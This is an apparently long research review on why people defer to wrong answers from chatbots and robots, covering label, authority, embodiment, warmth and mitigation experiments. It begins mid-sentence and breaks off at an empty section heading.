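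The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so people who moved their estimates further toward the advice became more accurate. The experiment shows that people preferred algorithms, not that they deferred to a wrong answer. Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than other people did, which made them less accurate.

The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after watching it make errors, whereas Logg's had seen no errors. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than the human. Dietvorst's participants also had to either hand over the whole task or keep it, while Logg's could move their estimates partway toward the algorithm's. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate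 and their own.

An unfamiliar algorithm thus seems to start with an advantage it can quickly lose. Similarly, in Jones's experiment with feedback, a mixed record hurt the AI advisor much more than the human one. People using a chatbot at home rarely see its answers marked right or wrong, so their situation is usually closer to that of Logg's participants.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

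Researchers testing whether a label makes people accept an error have to keep the error the same and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos did this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader, and then gave their own grade.

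The suggested grade of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. A list marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers only had to count. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one, in either direction. A teacher who kept the suggested grade would be 3 points away. The table gives the average distances.

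| Suggested grade of 5 | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had assigned the grade. Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, thinking an AI had assigned it made no reliable difference.

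Even the adjusted effect is only a tenth of the 3-point error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade were still 1.38 points off on average, even with the list in front of them. The suggested grade may have pulled their grades toward it regardless of its source, but this can't be confirmed because every teacher saw a suggestion. No group saw the grade without a source either, so the AI label could have made teachers more deferential, or a colleague's name could have made them more willing to correct the grade.

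Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. After grading, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. In an analysis of the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares total more than 100% because the researchers analyzed each quality separately.

This explanation does not fit well with the teachers' ratings. They rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. If perceived ability drove their decisions, they should have corrected the AI more than the colleague. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify keeping its mark.

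On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, scoring −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. One asked whether an AI could take account of a student's absence through illness. So people can object to an AI having authority and still let its mistake stand. However, no real student's grade was at stake, and the right grade is often less obvious in ordinary marking, which could make teachers rely more on the AI or look more closely at the work.

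### Moral advice from a chatbot or a philosopher

The label seems to matter even less for moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 British adults six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice, either selfish or altruistic, and said what the person should do. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

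On a 100-point scale, people who read the selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read the altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to their answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes other research in which more than 2,600 people also trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones. People's stated views of an advisor's authority can therefore be a poor guide to how much its advice influences them.

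A bad reputation made no more difference than the label did. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about problems they chose. One version gave useful answers and the other gave useless ones, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share of the work. People rated the useless version's advice 71 points lower on a 100-point scale. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma that participants had already answered, and were about equally persuasive.

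This may not be deference, since a poor advisor can still give good advice. A third study, with 663 people, tested this using a chatbot that always recommended the selfish choice but gave good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Absurd reasons, such as laptops with hurt feelings and fortune-telling squirrels, pushed people about 7 points away from the recommendation. Giving no reasons was about as persuasive as giving good ones. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough".

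That conclusion may go too far. The version without reasons restated the dilemma, including the higher price available online, which is the main reason to break the promise. Participants could have weighed that reason for themselves. As with Tamura's trolley dilemmas, changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake. The absurd reasons were the closest thing in the experiment to an obvious error, and people reacted against them.

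### Would an expert persona help a chatbot mislead people?

Companies can have a chatbot introduce itself as a doctor, a lawyer or a tutor. The closest tests of such expert personas are older experiments by Dijkstra and others, which Logg and colleagues summarize. People considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", a program meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning, than when the same argument came from a human. They still preferred the system after seeing it make errors.

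But the name "expert system" identifies the source as both a machine and an expert. To separate the two effects, researchers could have one chatbot give the same wrong answer as "your assistant" to some people and as "your cardiologist" to others. None of these label experiments did this, so their results cannot show how much a persona adds. A fair test would also have to keep the chatbot's writing style the same, since a persona might change it.

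The label experiments may disagree partly because they compared AI with different kinds of people. Logg's participants compared an algorithm with ordinary people, and the algorithm had an advantage. Goulas's teachers compared an AI with a fellow teacher, and the AI had an advantage only when it was harsh. Landes's participants compared a chatbot with a philosopher, and the chatbot had no advantage. People may be judging whether the machine is likely to know more than the human. But the tasks also differed, and none of these experiments compared an AI with both an ordinary person and an expert giving the same wrong answer.

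### Robots that give orders

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and urged them on when they hesitated. Many continued to the strongest shock. The other person was an actor who received no shocks. Researchers have since used robots as the experimenter, usually assigning a boring task instead of a cruel one.

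In *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), either a person or the small robot Nao told participants to keep renaming computer files by hand. The batches grew from 10 files to thousands, and the person or robot pressed participants to continue when they wanted to stop. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% obeyed the person, who wore a lab coat, and 46% obeyed the robot. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports further experiments, which suggest that about half of people will carry on under a robot's direction even after saying they want to stop. The robot's perceived authority seemed to matter more than its appearance.

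A 2025 Polish experiment by Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Franjo found a smaller gap with a similar task. SWPS University reports that 63% of participants obeyed the humanoid robot Pepper and 75% obeyed a person. But participants under the robot worked much less hard, changing 224 files on average compared with 355 under the person, and taking an average of 82 seconds per file instead of 23. Participants could count as obedient by staying at the desk, even if they did very little.

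The same researchers found no difference when the orders were to give electric shocks. In *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), 20 people took orders from a robot and 20 from a professor, and obedience was very high in both groups. According to Science in Poland, such experiments now stop at the tenth button, supposedly 150 volts, for ethical reasons. With groups of 20, a large difference can also go undetected. If 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, obedience to the robot would have to fall to 11 of 20 for a standard test to find a statistically significant difference.

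### Why obeying is not believing

Renaming files involves no answer to accept or reject, so these obedience rates are not follow rates. People who said they wanted to stop but continued may have done so to be polite, to help the research or to finish what they had agreed to do.

Participants also did not always treat the robot as the authority. In IEEE Spectrum's account of the file-renaming experiment, some people argued with the robot, some assumed it was malfunctioning, and some thought a person was in charge behind it. A participant could therefore obey the robot while believing it was broken, or obey it out of deference to the researchers, without trusting its judgment.

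Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, come closer to testing whether authority changes what people accept as true. In their experiment, the robot Pepper tried to get people to change their answers in difficult attention and memory tasks. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes the setup. There were 32 participants, aged 18 to 41. For half of them, Pepper ran the session alone, inviting them in and telling them to sit down. For the others, Saunderson was in charge and introduced Pepper as a helper. Participants answered, heard Pepper's suggestion and answered again.

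When the robot, Pepper, acted as a helper, it persuaded people about 60% of the time. When it was in charge, it persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women. Putting Pepper in charge seems to have reduced its influence on answers, though the researchers had expected the opposite from studies of human authority. Pepper was also more persuasive when it controlled rewards than when it controlled penalties.

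The robot may have lacked legitimacy as a boss, or people may have resented being told what to do. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* suggests that men in particular may have felt their status or autonomy was threatened. However, each condition had 16 people, so the figures for men and women may each be based on about eight.

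The helper may have been more persuasive simply because a trusted person had introduced it. Participants who met the helper had a researcher there to vouch for it, while those who met the robot in charge found no human in the room, and most of them were visibly uncomfortable at first. If so, human authority increased the robot's influence even though the robot's own authority did not. The study also counted any move toward the robot's suggestion, so its results do not show how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

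### When a company or hospital provides the chatbot

A traveler has better reason to believe an airline's chatbot about its refunds than a general chatbot, because the airline sets the refund policy. Blanchard and colleagues call systems like the airline's chatbot organization-backed advisors, meaning systems that an organization offers or that users can reasonably take to speak on its behalf. Their examples include customer service chatbots, medical assistants and tools that employers provide for staff.

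In a 2026 review of existing research, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that few studies have directly studied how people respond to errors from AI advisors. Most of the evidence comes from simulated advice, search tools and quizzes. The reviewers suggest that an organization's branding may make it harder for people to judge how far to trust an answer, but they say this too is understudied. The evidence they gathered doesn't establish whether people examine an answer less carefully because an organization provides it.

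In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer relied on misleading information from the airline's chatbot without checking it. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the information and that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. The ruling does not show whether the airline's name made the customer more likely to believe the chatbot.

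Researchers could test the effect of authority by showing people the same wrong answer about a refund or a drug dose on a company's page, a hospital's page and a page with no brand. They would also need to ask about topics other than the organization's own rules. A test limited to refunds would not show whether customers who trust an airline about its refund policy also trust it about visa requirements, where they may have no reason to.

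Organizational backing may already affect laboratory results. When a university gives participants a chatbot, they may assume that the researchers have checked it, which would make them follow its errors more often than they would at home. But some people expect psychologists to deceive them, which would have the opposite effect. Comparing two groups in the same laboratory can't show how much either assumption matters, because both groups know that the university supplied the chatbot.

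### Does authority affect children more than adults?

None of these experiments gave children and adults the same wrong answers from a machine while also varying the machine's authority. The closest is the Greek experiment, which compared teachers of different ages. When the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.46 points among teachers under 51 and made no reliable difference among older ones. This pattern is the opposite of the stereotype that older users are more trusting, but Goulas and colleagues caution that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the two age groups differed. The effect also appeared among teachers with more education and among those more confident with technology, so age may not have been the reason.

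Studies with children usually give the machine one fixed role. In *Comparing a Humanoid Tutor to a Human Tutor Delivering an Instructional Task* (2015), 27 students aged 11 to 15 learned to build a LEGO house from either a robot or a person. Both groups did equally well. The students asked the human tutor for help more often, but those with the robot were more eager to perform well. A robot can therefore act as a teacher and get students to follow its instructions. But the study did not test mistaken instructions, so the results are little evidence of whether students would have followed the robot into an error.

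In Vollmer's experiment, robots gave wrong answers, and children went along with them more than adults did. Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* warns that someone could use robots to manipulate children this way. But the robots acted as fellow participants, not as teachers. An adult who may have lent them some authority was there whenever children met them, so the experiment had no comparison group without that adult.

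What an adult tells a child about a machine can probably change how the child responds to it. But the Chinese experiment with a smart speaker can't isolate this effect, because the children heard examples of right and wrong answers as well as the experimenter's warning.

To test a teacher's influence, researchers could have the same robot give the same wrong answers in several classrooms. In some, the teacher would introduce it as a new science assistant. In others, it would arrive with a stranger or with no introduction. Children of different ages would write their answers privately, and adults would do the same on questions that left them as unsure as the children. Until someone runs such an experiment, a school cannot know whether a teacher's introduction makes pupils accept more of a robot's mistakes, or whether it affects seven-year-olds more than teenagers.

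## Does a physical body or a human-like manner add to deference?

A robot is usually more persuasive in the room than on a screen. But people also follow machines that have no body. In the best-known case of misplaced trust in a robot, people may have followed it more because there was smoke and they lacked alternatives than because of the robot itself. A warm conversational style may also make people accept more wrong answers, though there is less evidence for this.

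### The same robot in the room and on a screen

One experiment tested the effect of physical presence by having people help a humanoid robot move books, either with the robot in the room or over a live video feed. Both groups readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it. But when it made an unusual request, to throw books away, people were more likely to do so if it was in the room. Adding 3-D information to the video to make the robot's gestures clearer did not change the result, so the difference probably wasn't just due to people on video misunderstanding the request.

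*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots in the room with robots on video or animated characters. Robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen, and people also performed better with them and viewed them more positively. But people responded no differently to a robot on video than to an animated character, so Li attributes the benefit to physical presence rather than to having a body as such. The review assessed the direction of each effect but did not combine their sizes, so it shows that presence tends to help but not by how much.

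When a robot is more persuasive, people don't always accept more wrong answers, because its advice may be good. In another experiment, people who got health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than people who got it from a screen. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports an experiment in which 100 people solved puzzles. Some got personalized advice from a robot's voice, some from the robot on video and some from the robot in the room. The robot's physical presence improved learning. Only one group got randomized advice, so we can't tell from this comparison whether people would also take more bad advice from a robot in the room than from a voice.

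People may forget a wrong answer sooner when it comes from a physical robot, even if they go along with it at the time. In one comparison, people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than with a virtual one, perhaps because the real robot's novelty distracted them.

### A staged fire

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports a well-known experiment on trust in robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In it, 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

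The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette and four coauthors, 2016), all 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it fail minutes earlier. That is striking, but it doesn't mean that everyone would follow a robot that had failed. If the true rate were 79%, all 13 people in such a group would still follow it about one time in 20.

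The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up tests. Computerworld reports that five people followed the robot after seeing it break down, and that two followed it toward a dark room with furniture piled inside. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All five who didn't follow it were in the follow-up tests, so 11 of those 16 people did.

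Following the robot in the main experiment was not clearly a mistake, because the robot pointed to a real exit and the familiar way out was full of smoke. Its earlier failure to find a meeting room was also weak evidence about whether it knew the emergency exits. The dark room is a better test of deference to a wrong answer, but very few people faced that choice.

### Failed guides in virtual buildings

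People were much less forgiving in virtual buildings. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people recruited online find their way out of two computer mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot went straight to the exit, while a bad one either took a roundabout route or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

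Participants in the first experiment could earn a bonus that shrank over time. Those in the second were asked to imagine an emergency they would survive only if they got out within a minute. The table shows how many of the people who used the robot in the first maze chose it again.

| | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for speed | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Imagined emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

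In the imagined emergency, about half of the people with a bad robot gave it up after a single failure. In the bonus version, people reported far less trust in the bad robots, but the difference in how often they chose good and bad robots again could have been due to chance, so choosing a robot didn't necessarily mean trusting it. Some people thought a poor guide was better than none, and others were curious. In the imagined emergency, 13 of the 31 people who went back to a bad robot also gave curiosity as a reason.

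People can also keep following a virtual robot because they haven't noticed that it has failed. In pilot tests by Robinette and colleagues, some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was and then started again. The robot was only an image on their screens, so people can defer to a failing robot for a long time even when it has no physical body.

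### Danger, or nowhere else to go?

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people followed the faulty robot in the real building because they felt in danger. Fear might make people hand responsibility to someone or something else. But in the virtual buildings, people were less willing to return to a bad robot when they imagined being in danger than when they risked losing a dollar. If danger does increase deference, people may have to feel it rather than just imagine it.

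The real and virtual experiments also differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the robot's body. In the virtual buildings, the robot had already failed at the task it was about to repeat, and people decided calmly whether to use it. In the real building, people opened a door onto smoke and found a robot already pointing the way. No group in the real building got the same directions from a loudspeaker or a lighted arrow, so we can't tell whether the robot itself mattered.

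The robot's label may have been enough to convince people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after it has made mistakes. Georgia Tech's researchers also suggested that the robot became an authority figure. That would be surprising, because Pepper persuaded fewer people when it was in charge of a session. However, a command to leave a smoky building may seem more legitimate than a suggested answer to a memory question.

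Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, offer a simpler explanation, that people followed the robot because they saw no alternative. They object that the Georgia Tech team asked participants whether following the robot showed that they trusted it, which may have prompted them to say yes. In their own online survey, they asked 50 people to imagine a robot telling them to follow it during a fire alarm, and to explain why they would or wouldn't. The robot had no track record, but 94% said they would follow it. One wrote that "my only option is to follow", and another would rather take the chance that the robot belonged to the organization than risk being in a fire.

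Only 26% said they would hand over identification to a robot that asked for it, and 32% would unplug another robot's internet cable. If these people had simply trusted robots, the three figures should have been closer together. Telling people that a specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had sent the robot raised these two figures to 38% and 44%. People may be relying partly on whoever is responsible for the robot. This applies to staged fires too, since volunteers in a university building can expect the researchers to keep them safe.

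People's answers about an imagined fire are weak evidence of what they would do in a real one. But if people follow a robot for lack of alternatives, fewer should follow it when there is something else to follow. Researchers could check this by comparing evacuations with and without a crowd heading the other way. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which the robot's directions differed from the crowd's movement, but they were studying the effect of explanations. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions, even though they could have followed the crowd instead.

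Few researchers have tested evacuations with a physical robot. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers behind the staged fire, knew of only one such experiment from outside his own group. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that the robot in that experiment influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. Both experiments used a physical robot, but in the staged fire 26 out of 26 people followed it.

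How a robot guides people may also matter. In a virtual experiment by Wagner's group, people were significantly more likely to follow a single robot that led them all the way to the exit than a series of robots that each pointed to the next. People following the series have to decide whether to go along at every corner instead of only once.

### Odd requests and locked doors

People sometimes do what a faulty robot asks even when there is no emergency. Robinette and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) in which people carried out an odd request from a home robot despite its errors. They suggest that their own participants complied less because they were trying to evacuate quickly, but also note that Salem's team used a real-world setting while theirs was virtual.

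Someone who gets a strange request during an experiment may assume that the researchers have a reason for it and will take care of any damage. That assumption is less likely to explain compliance in a field test described in *Study: Do humans trust robots too much?*, a report reposted by the International Society for Presence Research. A robot approached people at a building and asked to be let in. People who were alone did so in 19% of trials, and groups did so in 71%. When the robot was inside and asked to be let out, people who were alone complied in 40% of trials, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 19% who let it in. Only one of the 108 people involved asked the robot whether it had card access.

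Groups may have felt safer, or they may only have needed one member willing to open the door. If each person independently had a 19% chance of agreeing, at least one member of a group of four would agree about 57% of the time (1 − 0.81⁴). The robot's physical presence can't explain the difference between 19% and 71%, because the robot was present in both cases.

### Why adults resist some groups of robots and not others

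One robot in a room can be persuasive, but groups of robots have not consistently produced conformity. Adults in Vollmer's line-matching experiment did not go along with three robots, and Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) also found no conformity to a group of robots. Salomons and colleagues (2018) did find some conformity when the questions were ambiguous.

The difference between normative and informational conformity can explain this. When the right line is obvious, the only pressure is to fit in, and adults may not care much about fitting in with three small robots. When a question is ambiguous, adults can treat the robots' answer as evidence even if they don't care about fitting in. Informational conformity doesn't require a body, since Jones's chatbots persuaded most people who were unsure.

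Three robots that agree may seem more convincing than one, but whether they should depends on how they reached their answers. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on a two-choice question. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that they are right when all three agree is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If all three robots run the same program and always give the same answer, the probability that the group is right is still only 0.70. A person who treats the robots as independent sources would be too confident in the group's answer. People can make the same mistake without robots, for example by asking one chatbot the same question in three browser tabs and treating the answers as independent.

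This explanation would be more convincing if researchers gave the same adults both obvious and ambiguous questions and let some answer in private. Privacy should reduce conformity if people are trying to fit in, but make little difference if they are treating the robots' answers as evidence.

### Shoulders, voices and small wheels

A machine can also seem human without being in the room. In another study, Weerawardhana's team showed 46 people videos of two robots making the same three requests. One robot, TIAGo, has a roughly human upper body, and the other, a Turtlebot, is a small box on wheels. The table shows how many people said they would comply.

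| Request | Box on wheels | Half-human robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 79% | 93% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% |
| Unplug another robot's cable | 88% | 66% |

The human-like robot, TIAGo, did better only in the fire scenario. Some people said that its broad shoulders made it look like a guide or a police officer, which is reassuring in an emergency but perhaps less so when a robot asks for a driver's license. Some found the small robot cute and unthreatening. People also preferred an automated voice for the fire, like the one used for station announcements, and a friendly tone for the other two requests.

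The individual percentages are rough because there were so few participants. Between 66% and 88% of these viewers said they would unplug the cable, compared with 32% in the online survey. The groups differed in how they took part and where the researchers recruited them, and either difference could have affected the answers more than the robots' shapes did.

Chatbots can have human-like features too, including names, avatars and emotional replies. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was more human-like. In another experiment they cite, people trusted an extroverted AI financial advisor more even though its guidance was worse. They also cite evidence that people find information more credible, and are worse at spotting inaccuracies in it, when they get it in a conversation rather than as static text. So some of the effect that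 people attribute to a face or a voice may come from the conversation itself.

### "Amazing question!"

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth by giving half of their participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one. Both chatbots gave the same right and wrong answers, but the warm one reworded them with emojis and emotional words. It opened each answer with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further.

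When the chatbot was warm, the odds that people agreed with its wrong answers roughly doubled (an estimated log-odds effect of 0.72, or an odds ratio of about 2.05). Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about 67% of them. Being one standard deviation more trusting of chatbots in general had about the same effect (0.71).

Warmth did not detectably affect whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. For all six questions, 82 participants visited websites other than AI tools, while 63 did so for none. Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflicted, warmth nudged people toward the chatbot's answer without their noticing. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them disliked it. But people may not mention an influence they are aware of, so the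 small number of mentions is weak evidence that the influence was subconscious.

Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers (p = .030), but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, at 0.66, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people agree with a chatbot somewhat more whether it is right or wrong. When the analysis combined right and wrong answers, the effect was smaller and not significant (0.47, p = .077).

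Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. There were four options, so some people who agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer would otherwise have picked another wrong one, and agreeing did not lower their scores. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy. People rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one, so a colder chatbot might have shown a bigger contrast.

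### Body, social presence or situation?

Li found that a robot on video had no advantage over an animated character, which suggests that having a body is not what makes people defer. Social presence, the sense of being with someone, better fits the differences between meeting a robot in the room and seeing it on a screen. A request from a screen is easier to ignore than one from something standing a few feet away. A warm chatbot might create a weaker sense of presence through words alone, although Yazan and colleagues did not test this.

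Social presence explains compliance with odd requests better than it explains belief in wrong answers. Most of these experiments measured whether people went somewhere, opened something or threw something away, all of which people can do out of politeness. Responses also differed most by situation. People said they would follow an unfamiliar robot in a fire 94% of the time but would give it their identification only 26% of the time, and adults' responses to groups of robots depended on how obvious the answer was.

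To measure how a body affects people's belief in an AI's answers, researchers could present the same language model as text, a voice, an avatar and a robot, giving the same wrong answers each time. They would need to fix the wording in advance, because a model might phrase its answers differently when speaking aloud. They would also need to ask people for their answers again after removing the machine, because an effect that depends on social presence should shrink once the machine is gone.

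Vollmer's robots swayed seven- to nine-year-olds but not adults, which suggests that robots' social presence may affect children more. But a body seems to matter little when children judge whether a machine is a reliable source of information. Preschoolers stopped trusting an inaccurate voice assistant much as they did an inaccurate robot, and a competent robot's shape did not affect whether they learned from it. An experiment could show Vollmer's three robots to some children on a screen and to others in the room, to test whether the robots' physical presence caused the conformity or whether children would conform just as much without it.

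## Which measures reduce deference to wrong answers, and by how much?

Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on their performance reduced how often they followed a chatbot's wrong answers from 80% to 58%, without making them reject more of its correct ones. Warnings have had smaller and less consistent effects. People liked having the assistant ask questions before it answered, but this made them accept more errors.

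### When suspicion costs more than it saves

A measure that makes people reject wrong answers may also make them reject right ones. On a question with two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the other one. The change in the share of questions that people get right is therefore

(1 − p) × W − p × R

where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, W is the number of percentage points by which the measure lowers acceptance of wrong answers, and R is the same for right answers.

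Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points and of right answers by 5. With two possible answers to each question, people would get 7.5 more questions right in every 100 if half of the AI's answers were wrong, but 2.5 fewer if only 10% were wrong. Many experiments plant errors in half of the answers or more, which makes general suspicion look more useful than it would be with an accurate assistant at home. When there are more than two possible answers, the warning helps less, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

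### Pay and feedback together

In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people the same kind of puzzles and optional chatbot as before. Of these people, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and saw after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
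|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer, if they opened the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed a wrong answer, if they opened the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People followed right answers more often and wrong answers less often, so this measure passes the test at any level of AI accuracy. The gap between the two follow rates grew from about 8 percentage points to 34.5, which means people became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

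The harm done by the wrong answers did not shrink with pay and feedback, however. People scored 12 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none when they had neither pay nor feedback, and 19 points lower when they had both. The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. People who were paid and got feedback solved far more puzzles alone, so they had more correct answers to lose. Some of them may have rejected the chatbot's wrong answers because they had already solved the puzzle, not because they had become warier of it.

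Shaw and Nave never tested pay and feedback separately. Jones's experiments show that feedback alone can make people discount a bad advisor. Outside a laboratory, though, feedback is harder to provide than pay, because someone has to know the right answer.

### Pay alone

Marcoccia and colleagues tested financial incentives without feedback, using their questions about films. In three experiments with about 800 people each, some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the second and third of these, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. The table compares these participants with those paid a flat fee.

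| | Ratings of confidence | Reminders | Reminders, AI answer always shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers: AI, flat fee | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| Right answers: AI, money at stake | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Right answers: no AI, money at stake | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| "I don't know": AI, flat fee | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| "I don't know": AI, money at stake | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| "I don't know": no AI, money at stake | 21% | 41% | 39% |

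On average, having money at stake raised the accuracy of people with the AI from about 9% to 16%, and their share of "I don't know" answers from about 1% to 6%. Both figures stayed well below those for people who had no AI. When people had to ask for the AI's answer, those with money at stake asked a little less often. In the experiment with reminders, for example, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without money at stake.

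Under these rules, someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing. Someone with average results would have lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with 3 to 8 cents without it.

Their confidence ratings explain why they kept answering. When they had the AI and money was at stake, people were 73.5% confident on average. If that had been their true chance of being right, each answer would have earned them an average of 4.7 cents, so by their own estimate it made sense to answer. A bonus gives people a reason to be careful, but no information about whether the AI is wrong.

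The AI's advice was almost always wrong, so these experiments can't show whether money would also have made people reject good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues link their results to older research by Skitka and others, in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on faulty automation. Accountability may be easier to arrange in a workplace than a payment for every correct answer.

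### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are easy to add, and many chatbots already carry one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several versions using their invented disease and a simulated AI that misdiagnosed one kind of tissue sample every time. In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third, some people read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased.

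The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the samples that the AI got wrong. The last column covers samples that were just as close to the dividing line but that the AI got right.

| Experiment | Message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 6% |
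| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI | 4% | 13% |

The warnings did no detectable harm when the AI was right, probably because people could check the answer by looking. Most readers warned about a chatbot's history of medieval France would have no such way to check it, so they could only trust all of it less.

In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the group told that the AI was "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group given no information, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The group told that it was "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state an AI's risk of error than its accuracy, but their results only partly support this, because they don't show that one wording works better than the other. In earlier experiments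 by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, people accepted less advice after reading about an AI's performance, whichever wording the researchers used.

The effect of the general warning is also hard to judge, because it lowered errors by 13 points in the second experiment but by a nonsignificant 3 points in the third. The two experiments used nearly identical procedures, so chance may explain much of the difference. Combining them gives error rates of roughly 24% with the warning and 32% without it. Even if the true effect is 8 points, people who read the warning still made several times as many of these errors as people who had no AI.

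### Discrediting the source or correcting the claim

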